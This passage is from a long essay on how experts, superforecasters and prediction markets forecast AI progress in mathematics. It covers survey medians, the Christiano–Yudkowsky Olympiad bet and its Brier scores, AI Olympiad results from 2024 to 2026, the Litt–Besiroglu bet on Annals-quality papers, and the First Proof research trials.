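An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and has found a gap of more than 50 years in every wave of its survey, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

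Grace and colleagues consider several explanations without settling on one. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have pictured manual work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks, or estimated when employers would actually adopt the machines. The order of the questions could also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

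In 2023 the most common category for the last job to be automated was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. The category also includes software developers and other computing jobs, so this is not a forecast about mathematicians, but it does show that respondents expected work close to their own to be automated late. In 2016 respondents were grouped by whether they had studied in Europe, Asia or North America, and each group put the automation of AI researchers at least 80 years away, though the survey's date for machines doing every task was 45 years away.

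In 2023 the researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, but to solve a long-standing mathematical problem only by 2050. These dates seem odd together, though both could be right, since machines could surpass every mathematician and still fail at a problem that had defeated all of them. Different people also answered the two questions. Still, the dates would make more sense if few respondents were thinking about research mathematics when they read "every task".

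Changing the definition doesn't always change the forecast date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that asked about machines doing "every or almost every task" that humans can do. The median date was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts had found in 2016, even though the target was easier and should have produced an earlier date. Respondents may react more to the general picture a question suggests, such as a capable machine or a world without jobs, than to its exact terms.

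### Which targets machines have met

Machines reached the Putnam target much earlier than the researchers expected. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The score was self-reported and the problems had been public for almost a year, but it was consistent with the models' results at the Mathematical Olympiad a few months earlier. The median forecast in the 2016 survey was about 25 years too late. The 2023 respondents came closer, even though leading models were struggling with arithmetic at about that time, according to Understanding AI.

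It is harder to say whether machines can now do the work of a top-journal author. Quanta Magazine judged in April 2026 that some AI results were on a par with discoveries in professional journals, though none was a world-beating breakthrough. In an essay for fellow mathematicians, Avigad (2026) writes that AI can prove research-level theorems, both formally and informally. If the target were only to prove a publishable theorem, machines would have met it about 20 years before the median forecast from 2023. The full wording requires a machine to do this routinely, at the level of a top journal, and with theorems it formulated itself. OpenAI's refutation of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 doesn't meet the last condition, because Erdős posed the conjecture.

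The same result more plausibly meets the target about long-standing problems. Erdős's question had been open for 80 years, and the model found the construction itself. A strict judge could object that the question is not as famous as a Millennium Prize Problem, but the survey gave those problems only as an example. That objection does not apply to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where only the amount of human input would be in dispute. Judged by either result, the 2023 median of 2050 was more than two decades too late.

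The researchers also seem to have got the order wrong. They expected machines to produce top-journal theorems routinely about five years before solving a long-standing problem. That order makes sense if famous problems are simply harder, but producing top-journal theorems also requires finding something worth proving, and a famous problem already provides that.

### Low response rates, outsiders and quick answers

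The response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so the medians could mislead if those who replied think differently from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says such rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% could be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. Few people who started the survey dropped out.

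Much of this dispute concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, the subject of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the discussion thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano illustrated how large the bias could be. If researchers who worry about AI were three times as likely as others to reply, 40% of respondents might hold a view that only 20% of the field holds.

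The forecast dates, by contrast, may be later than a representative sample would have given. In 2023 people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey also think that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. If these researchers also expect faster progress, including more of them would have made the dates earlier. Seniority seems to matter less. Those who replied in 2016 had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for those who did not, but more senior respondents did not give noticeably different dates.

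Another objection is that the respondents are not mathematicians. They may know how fast models are improving without knowing what separates a top-journal theorem from an ordinary one. Grace and colleagues accept the broader criticism that their respondents are AI experts with no special skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly. They argue that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to guess, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

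Averaging forecasts only helps if some are too early and others too late, so that the errors cancel. The 2016 respondents' combined forecast for the Putnam was off by about 25 years. Even with only 45 respondents, random error is unlikely to explain a miss that large. It seems more likely to reflect a shared belief that mathematics would be among the last things machines learned to do.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks respondents did not consider their answers carefully enough. He points to the gap between their forecasts for tasks and for occupations, and asks whether they expect machines to be better at everything for several generations before they can take over every job. The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes, which left little time to consider what writing mathematics for top journals would require.

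AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered. It also varies the form of its questions to find out how much this affects the answers. These are good ways to detect unstable opinions, but they don't make the opinions more stable. Grace and colleagues treat the effects of question form as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. AI Impacts recommends using the forecasts as rough estimates, arguing that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future and would otherwise rely on an unstated one.

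### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It chooses its experts rather than writing to everyone who has published in certain places, and it surveys the same panel repeatedly. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

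Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by various dates. LEAP (2025) lists 277 experts, with no separate group for mathematicians: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The other respondents were 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

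*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Aigazine, a secondary source, gives 20% by 2030. A straight line between these points crosses 50% around 2037 or 2038, more than a decade before AI Impacts' median of 2050 for a similar target. Two more years of progress and the choice of experts could each explain part of the difference.

The wording probably matters too, because to "substantially assist" is much easier than to solve a problem without human input. A computer met the lower standard in 1976 with the four-colour theorem. A machine that checked the cases in someone else's proof of the Riemann hypothesis could meet the LEAP target but fall well short of the AI Impacts one.

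LEAP's experts also disagreed a good deal. About half the total variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Aigazine reports that 23% of them expected machines to solve FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, by 2030. In September 2026, ten months after the institute published LEAP's first results, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch had declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated, meaning the top scores were too high for it to distinguish the best models.

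Experts gave later dates on a broader LEAP question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026 for a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which would include mathematics. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median date is later.

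### Surveys of mathematicians

No known survey has asked a broad sample of mathematicians for dates like these. The closest evidence comes from dsleo (2025), who interviewed 30 mathematicians in *The Social Proof* about how they were using AI in their research. They used it to navigate the literature, to draft code and documents, and occasionally for help with a technical lemma. Their main complaints were invented citations and the awkwardness of working through a chat window. dsleo concluded that the near future would bring better tools for search and understanding, not an "ultimate prover".

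The interviews appeared in December 2025, five months before OpenAI's model refuted the unit-distance conjecture. They are useful evidence of how mathematicians were using AI then, but someone who uses a model mainly to search the literature may have little idea of what the strongest systems can prove. A proper survey of mathematicians would need to record each respondent's experience with those systems and ask separately about proving theorems and choosing which ones to prove, which AI Impacts combined in a single task.

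## Forecasts of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the organisers choose the problems and the contestants solve them, so the contest tests proving theorems separately from choosing them. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, and have four and a half hours a day to solve them using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants receive a gold medal, according to the news site IT-Online. The cutoff for gold varies by year. In 2025 it was 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions.

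Leonardo de Moura (2019), the creator of Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge to Lean's users in September 2019. The project aimed to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Daniel Selsam, one of its founders, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that Olympiad problems were the hardest that "smart people can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". Under the proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and have to return a formal proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. It would have the same time as a human contestant, no internet access and no partial credit, and its makers would have to release it as open source before the contest began.

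These conditions prevent disputes over grading, but they also make the target depend on one proof language and on a company's willingness to publish its program, neither of which has much to do with mathematical ability. Most forecasters therefore kept the gold medal and dropped some of the other conditions.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, were looking for a disagreement that events would settle soon. Christiano expected AI to have large and fairly steady effects on the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought big advances could arrive with little warning. An AI winning Olympiad gold within a few years would fit Yudkowsky's view better.

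Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if machines made shocking progress on theorem proving in 2023 and won gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. Another participant noted that on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the chance of the Grand Challenge being met by 2025 was about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky thought 8% was too low and put the chance at 16% or more.

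Christiano then went through the contests from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done in each. Gold looked possible in two, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in four. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold, and some contests included several problems that a machine could solve by routine calculation. A program could also try a new contest every year until it got an easy one. For these reasons, he raised his estimate to 8%.

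His 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the final terms of the bet. An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest had to be able to win gold in it, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. He put the chance of a machine solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6, in any of those years at only 4%, because he doubted that routine calculation would be enough. A silver or bronze would not have surprised him.

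Yudkowsky gave no detailed account of how a machine would win. He suspected that theorem proving had received too little effort and lacked one key idea, as Go had before AlphaGo. He also thought that people could rarely rule out an advance more than about two years ahead, however confident they sounded, and he gave the 16% figure largely because he was unwilling to rule gold out.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to abilities far beyond human ones, from 30% to 50%. These are large changes to base on one contest, especially as he described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

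Even these terms left room for dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Under Yudkowsky's wording, a winning system produced in December 2025 could have counted even if a company had trained it, perhaps accidentally, on that year's problems. The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* avoided part of the problem by resolving to "yes" if either man acknowledged success, although one trader complained that this made "yes" too easy.

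### Forecasts by groups

Three months before that discussion, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a collection of contest problems easier than the Olympiad's. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, competing for a $5,000 prize pool, predicted that this would rise to 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. The last figure surprised Steinhardt, who had expected much slower progress. His doctoral student Alexander Wei thought everyone else was too optimistic and predicted 30% by July 2025.

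On 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline, Google released a result of 50.3%. The forecasters had expected about that score in 2025. The result was also well above the range they had thought 90% likely to contain the 2022 score.

The small prizes cannot fully explain the underestimate, though they may have discouraged careful work. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, which gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. His follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), adds that he and the other experts he had talked to also underestimated progress.

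Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could have learned from that error, since they kept updating their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after the MATH surprise. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months that year making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Experts on AI gave 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH and two other AI tests, and the superforecasters were further off each time.

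Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) kept the Grand Challenge's condition that the program be open source. The median forecast for the Grand Challenge was 2039 in November 2021. After the MATH result, it moved from about ten years away to about seven. By October 2024, the median on Metaculus was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025 and a quarter after October 2028.

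The open-source condition probably made these dates later. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* covered any language model the public could use, whether or not its makers published the code. Its median in March 2025 was 21 November 2025, about eight months earlier than the date forecast in October for open-source systems. But only 15 people had answered, and they had seen several more months of progress.

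### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Contest | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | the contest's own graders |
| 2025 | experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei), dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | the organisers, by Xiaohongshu's account |
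| 2026 | four other models, tested by an investor | 42 | AI agents |

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, for a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Gowers, a former gold medallist, and Myers, who won gold twice, marked the solutions (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, solved the problem that contestants found hardest, according to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. But the systems took two to three days, so the result did not meet Christiano's conditions for gold or for the hardest problem.

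A year later, models from two companies scored exactly the gold cutoff. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the companies' announcements. Each model solved every problem except the sixth, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical language within the contest's time limit. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's 35 points and said that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI did not take part in the official assessment. Instead, three former medallists graded each of its model's proofs and had to agree on the score. Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI team, had earlier predicted a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025.

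Tao warned against comparing AI results directly with those of human contestants. A team's results would improve greatly, he wrote, if its leader gave the students several days, rewrote the questions, let them work together or submitted only the best of six attempts. The leader could also withdraw a team that had done badly without anyone finding out. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. These details matter less for the forecasts than for ranking companies, since very few people could win gold even with the same help.

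In *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), a third company, Harmonic, announced formally verified solutions to the 2025 problems, so nobody had to check the proofs by hand.

The result settled the bet, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve "yes", but it did not settle the Grand Challenge. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, pointed out to Lean's users that Google's model was proprietary, and another user added that it had not used Lean. The model would not automatically win the $5 million AIMO Prize either, because a system must enter a competition that the prize's organisers approve.

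Christiano's other forecast held up. No system built in time is known to have solved the hardest problem under the agreed conditions in any of the four contests. If the bet had run one more year, he might have lost that part too. At the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) quotes Xiaohongshu's statement that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading.

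The article also reports that Deedy Das, a technology investor, got perfect scores from four other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's Romanian report *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that AI agents graded those attempts. These scores are therefore weaker evidence than the two results that reportedly went through official grading.

### Scoring the two men

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

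$$B=(p-o)^2.$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

A machine did win gold in time, so $o=1$. Christiano's forecast of 8% gives a difference of $0.08-1=-0.92$, which squares to a score of 0.8464. Yudkowsky's 16% gives a difference of $0.16-1=-0.84$ and a score of 0.7056. Yudkowsky did better, but both did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

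Without a gold medal, Christiano would have scored $0.08^2=0.0064$ and Yudkowsky $0.16^2=0.0256$. Yudkowsky therefore stood to beat Christiano by 0.1408 if a machine won gold and to lose by 0.0192 if none did. If the real chance was $q$, his forecast was the better one on average when

$$0.1408\,q>0.0192\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ was above 12%, halfway between the two forecasts. The result makes a chance above 12% more plausible, but a single event cannot establish it. An event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten.

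Christiano had proposed a different score, in which each "bit" of credit stands for a factor of two. Yudkowsky would earn one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that twice the probability Christiano did. Otherwise Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of no gold was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano first suggested that after a gold, observers should give Yudkowsky's opinions twice the weight of his own, but he later withdrew this because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. Withdrawing it seems right, and the same caution applies to the larger argument about sudden leaps. Silver in 2024, gold in 2025 and apparently perfect scores in 2026 came earlier than Christiano expected, but they look more like steady progress than one large jump.

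### Why most forecasts were too late

Low scores on a new test are weak evidence that it will stay hard, but many forecasters seem to have read scores like the 6.9% on MATH as a sign that progress would be slow. A reader of Steinhardt's results objected that people had tried only a couple of models on the problems, with fairly basic methods, so nobody knew how much better a serious attempt would do. Scores on another test, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

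Christiano recognised that theorem proving had attracted little investment and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He could therefore have forecast a very wide range of dates, but he relied more on his sense of which problems looked hard for a machine. He also tried to ignore what he knew about companies' plans, although the outcome would depend heavily on whether a large company made a serious attempt.

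Forecasters also had specialised programs in mind. One former Olympiad medallist, who had served on the jury of another hard contest, replied to Christiano by working out how such programs might score enough points. A program that turned geometry into algebra could score 14, and the rest might come from easier problems in other areas. This was a fair guess at how the 2024 systems would work, but general-purpose language models won gold in 2025. Thaman wrote afterwards that the assumption of a formal proof system "turned out to be weak".

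The superforecasters may have had another reason to underestimate AI progress. Across the tournament's 38 settled questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Someone who has learned to expect little change will do well on such questions but badly on AI. However, the participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, including how much the cost of green hydrogen would fall and how fast carbon capture would grow.

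The early forecasters who came closest had mostly allowed for more surprises, rather than worked out a better plan for winning gold. One reader of Christiano's post gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the contest would be easier for machines than most people thought. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, three days before the contest. Even traders who had seen the previous year's silver thought gold slightly less likely than not.

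After the result, another commentator argued that a simple trend would have predicted it. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Three doublings in nine months would bring that to 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes per problem that Olympiad contestants have on average. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a reader objected that it is easy to choose the right assumptions once the answer is known.

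Forecasts made in advance from recent results are better evidence. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead, and the best score rose from 2% to 24% while the survey was running. Forecasters can also expect too much after recent progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which did not happen.

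### Contest problems and research

Litt urged caution a few days after the 2025 contest, in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduces. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt listed several possible obstacles to autonomous research, including long-term planning and consistency, a shortage of training data, and unclear rewards. He thought gold obviously did not show that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near, but he said some of the obstacles might soon be overcome. Just before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that some results would generate hype but reveal little new.

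Among people, success in contests correlates with success in research. Google DeepMind notes that many Fields medallists represented their countries at the Olympiad. But a teenager who wins gold usually has abilities that the contest does not test directly, and a machine that wins gold may lack them. As Christiano and his readers discussed, a program can prove some contest inequalities with routine algebra, even though people find them hard. A machine could score points on such problems without getting any better at research.

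Progress was faster than Litt's caution would have suggested. OpenAI's refutation of the unit-distance conjecture came ten months after the gold medal. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) lists several other research results from the summer of 2026. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved, in eleven days. The medal itself did not demonstrate an ability to do research, because the later systems were different models with more training and often more computing time. Still, the techniques that produced gold seem to have been useful beyond contests.

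After the 2025 contest, Litt asked whether the winning models had submitted wrong answers to problem 6, because a tool that cannot recognise its own failures is much less useful to a mathematician. Wei replied that OpenAI's model had recognised that it had no correct solution. But seven months later, in the First Proof trial on research problems, OpenAI could not tell which of its solutions were correct.

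A contest also does not test whether a machine can find a good question. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues had proposed the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, for this. An AI passes if, without human guidance, it produces a precise conjecture that is interesting and difficult enough for mathematicians to work on. In September 2026, two months after the perfect Olympiad scores, He wrote that no major conjecture from an AI had passed.

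## The Litt–Besiroglu bet on top-journal papers

In March 2025, four months before machines won gold at the Olympiad, Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu that machines would not be writing some of the best research papers in mathematics by 2030. Litt works mostly on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for reinforcement learning. Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3:1, which correspond to a 25% chance that machines would succeed. Less than a year later, Litt wrote that he expected to lose.

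### The terms

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about what machines will do in research: some AI tools will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. The bet specifies most of these terms. According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the page of a prediction market on the bet, the best AI models of March 2030 must be able to generate number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt judges the result.

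The *Annals* is the most prestigious journal in mathematics, and one trader estimated that it publishes about 40 papers a year. Fixing the standard at 2025 protects Besiroglu if machines later send journals many good theorems and editors become more selective. If the bet had been about papers that any respectable journal would publish, he might have won by 2026. Litt's later summary of the terms refers to "the best few papers published in 2025", which is a higher standard than a typical *Annals* paper and could take machines years longer to meet.

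The restriction to number theory also works against Besiroglu, who could otherwise win in whichever field is easiest for machines. Requiring success in every field would make the bet harder still. In July 2025 Litt opened a market on roughly that, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025), on whether public AI tools will outperform most professional mathematicians in all areas by July 2028. Traders gave it a 30% chance that August. Its deadline is 20 months earlier than the bet's, but its standard is most professionals rather than the *Annals*, so comparing the two prices doesn't isolate the effect of the field.

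Besiroglu clarified that the AI must do novel research, not just write a paper that could pass as research. The terms do not specify who chooses the question. One trader pointed out that if a person can give the AI a famous conjecture, disproving it could be enough. If the AI had to find its own question, it would also need to pass something like He's Birch Test, and the expected date would be later. If a mathematician could steer the work, the date would be much earlier.

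Litt explained that the $100,000 limit was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. It covers running the model but not training it, and is not adjusted for inflation. It will probably become easier to meet, since the computing needed for a given result tends to get cheaper. Removing the limit would help Besiroglu, because a company could then spend millions on one paper, while lowering it to $1,000 would hurt him. A trader asked whether failed attempts count toward the limit. Another thought they did, which would mean the average cost per successful paper must stay under $100,000. In that case, a run costing $5,000 would have to succeed at least one time in twenty. The limit does not cover the experts needed to find the one good paper among the twenty.

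Litt is both a party to the bet and its judge, but he has said how he would decide close cases. He means to favour Besiroglu if the situation is unclear, for example if models write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He also takes the bet to require a repeatable ability, though he would make an exception for a single achievement on the scale of an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The condition would be met earlier if any one good paper counted, and later if the *Annals* had to accept the paper, since refereeing is slow and the editors might refuse work by a machine.

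### Why Litt doubted, and what changed his mind

Litt explained himself most fully after he made the bet. In the remarks Willison quotes, he thought obstacles such as long-term planning and unclear rewards also kept AI from doing many other jobs. Long tasks were another obstacle. They are hard because errors accumulate. A model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 200-step argument without a mistake only about 13% of the time, unless it can find and repair its errors.

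He also had reasons to discount high scores on contest-style tests. In an interview with Epoch AI, he said that contest mathematics draws on a finite set of known techniques, while research does not. He said models had "not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required", and he thought their abilities could stay uneven for a long time. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) similarly described AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors.

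These were good reasons to doubt that machines could write an *Annals* paper in 2025, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could in 2030, because none of them implied how long the obstacles would last.

In February 2026 Litt published an essay called *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* reproduces the passage about the bet, where he writes, "I now expect to lose this bet." He had gradually moved his dates forward over the previous year. He wrote the essay because he realised he had misjudged what existing models could do, "let alone near-future models". He added that the misjudgement had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content.

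The odds Litt gave in 2025 suggest that he put Besiroglu's chances of winning below 25%. When he later expected to lose, he presumably put them above 50%, so his estimate had at least doubled in eleven months. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the results of First Proof, the February trial on research problems, inspired the essay. Litt told the magazine that the models had done better than he expected.

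Litt can concede the bet without concluding that mathematicians will soon have nothing to do. The library in his title is an imaginary one that holds every possible proof, written by superintelligent machines. Mathematicians who walked into it could prove nothing new, but Litt thinks they would be delighted and start reading. He told Scientific American that he expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years' time, with the help of these tools.

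### The market on the bet

Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, had been more optimistic than Litt for some time. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% on 28 October 2025. It had fallen to 56% on Besiroglu's page by 17 December but was back at 63% by 19 April 2026, with about 290 traders, up from 190. Litt's concession came between the last two dates, but the April price was no higher than October's.

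That looks low, given that the man who decides the outcome expects to lose. Some traders doubted that a company's claim of autonomy could be trusted when there was so much money to be made from apparent advances in AI. Another trader had used public models for research, found that they constantly made serious mistakes on non-standard questions, and put the chance in single digits.

One trader thought that a "yes" would mean a runaway acceleration of AI was already under way. At $100,000 a paper, he reasoned, a company could match the *Annals*' yearly output for about $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which he guessed would be worth more than a year of all human research in mathematics. Machines that good at mathematics would also be good at designing better AI. His calculation works only if a model able to write some *Annals*-level papers in number theory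 could write thousands across all of mathematics at the same price. The model could easily run out of suitable questions long before it had written that many.

Another trader gave a probability of more than 70% to machines being competitive with top mathematicians and less than 35% to their being dominant, a distinction that the bet's terms don't make clearly. Litt has described the bet as a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage in research, which sounds more like dominance, but its literal terms require only papers of a certain standard in one field.

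### First Proof

A model could do well on published research problems by reproducing memorized answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this by sharing ten questions from their unpublished work and keeping the answers encrypted for a short time. The questions were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem, and each had a known proof of at most five pages. Anyone could try them for a week.

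Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together the two companies solved about eight problems, at least in part. Before the trial, the best public models had solved only two in the organisers' own tests. Outside groups that had several models check one another's work added just one more. Scientific American suggests that the companies may have had better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said that no human had intervened, but the organisers could not verify this.

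They also did not grade the answers, so these counts come from informal discussion. Litt described the wrong answers as "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They were hard to spot because models overstate results from the literature or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. The organisers collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages, and contributors agreed not to discuss them with AI systems except under controlled conditions. Several leading models had already failed on all ten in attempts lasting up to 30 minutes. The organisers then ran every system on machines they rented, and gave each one 24 hours for the whole set, with no human input after the start. Unreleased models could not enter. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took part, along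 with three academic harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine their work.

Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, much as they would for a journal. Each solution went to two or three of them under the name of an animal, so they did not know which system had written it. The possible ratings were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, and reject. An error was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without a further check.

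Together, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems, though no single system necessarily passed on all seven. On two more, the best attempt needed major revisions. How long a problem had taken people did not predict whether a system would solve it. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks for a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on a geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. This weakens any forecast that relies on how long people take, including Litt's point that good research takes months or years.

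Richard Schwartz's problem is the closest to the bet's standard. It is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he published in the *Annals* in 2025, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof to the variant. Several of the solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The systems therefore did what he expected of a good student, without having to find an original proof like the one the *Annals* published.

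Abouzaid and colleagues also found that solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones. They planned a third batch for August to October 2026. In October, the mathematician Geordie Williamson wrote in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that this batch was under way. He thought the series was still too short for meaningful extrapolation, but probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians. None of the batches tests whether a machine can find a good question, and the organisers say they have no concrete proposal for testing this.

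### The unit-distance result

On 20 May 2026, about a week before the organisers of First Proof ran their second batch, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Tsimerman and Litt, released a check of the argument the same day, so Litt, who judges the bet, knows this result well.

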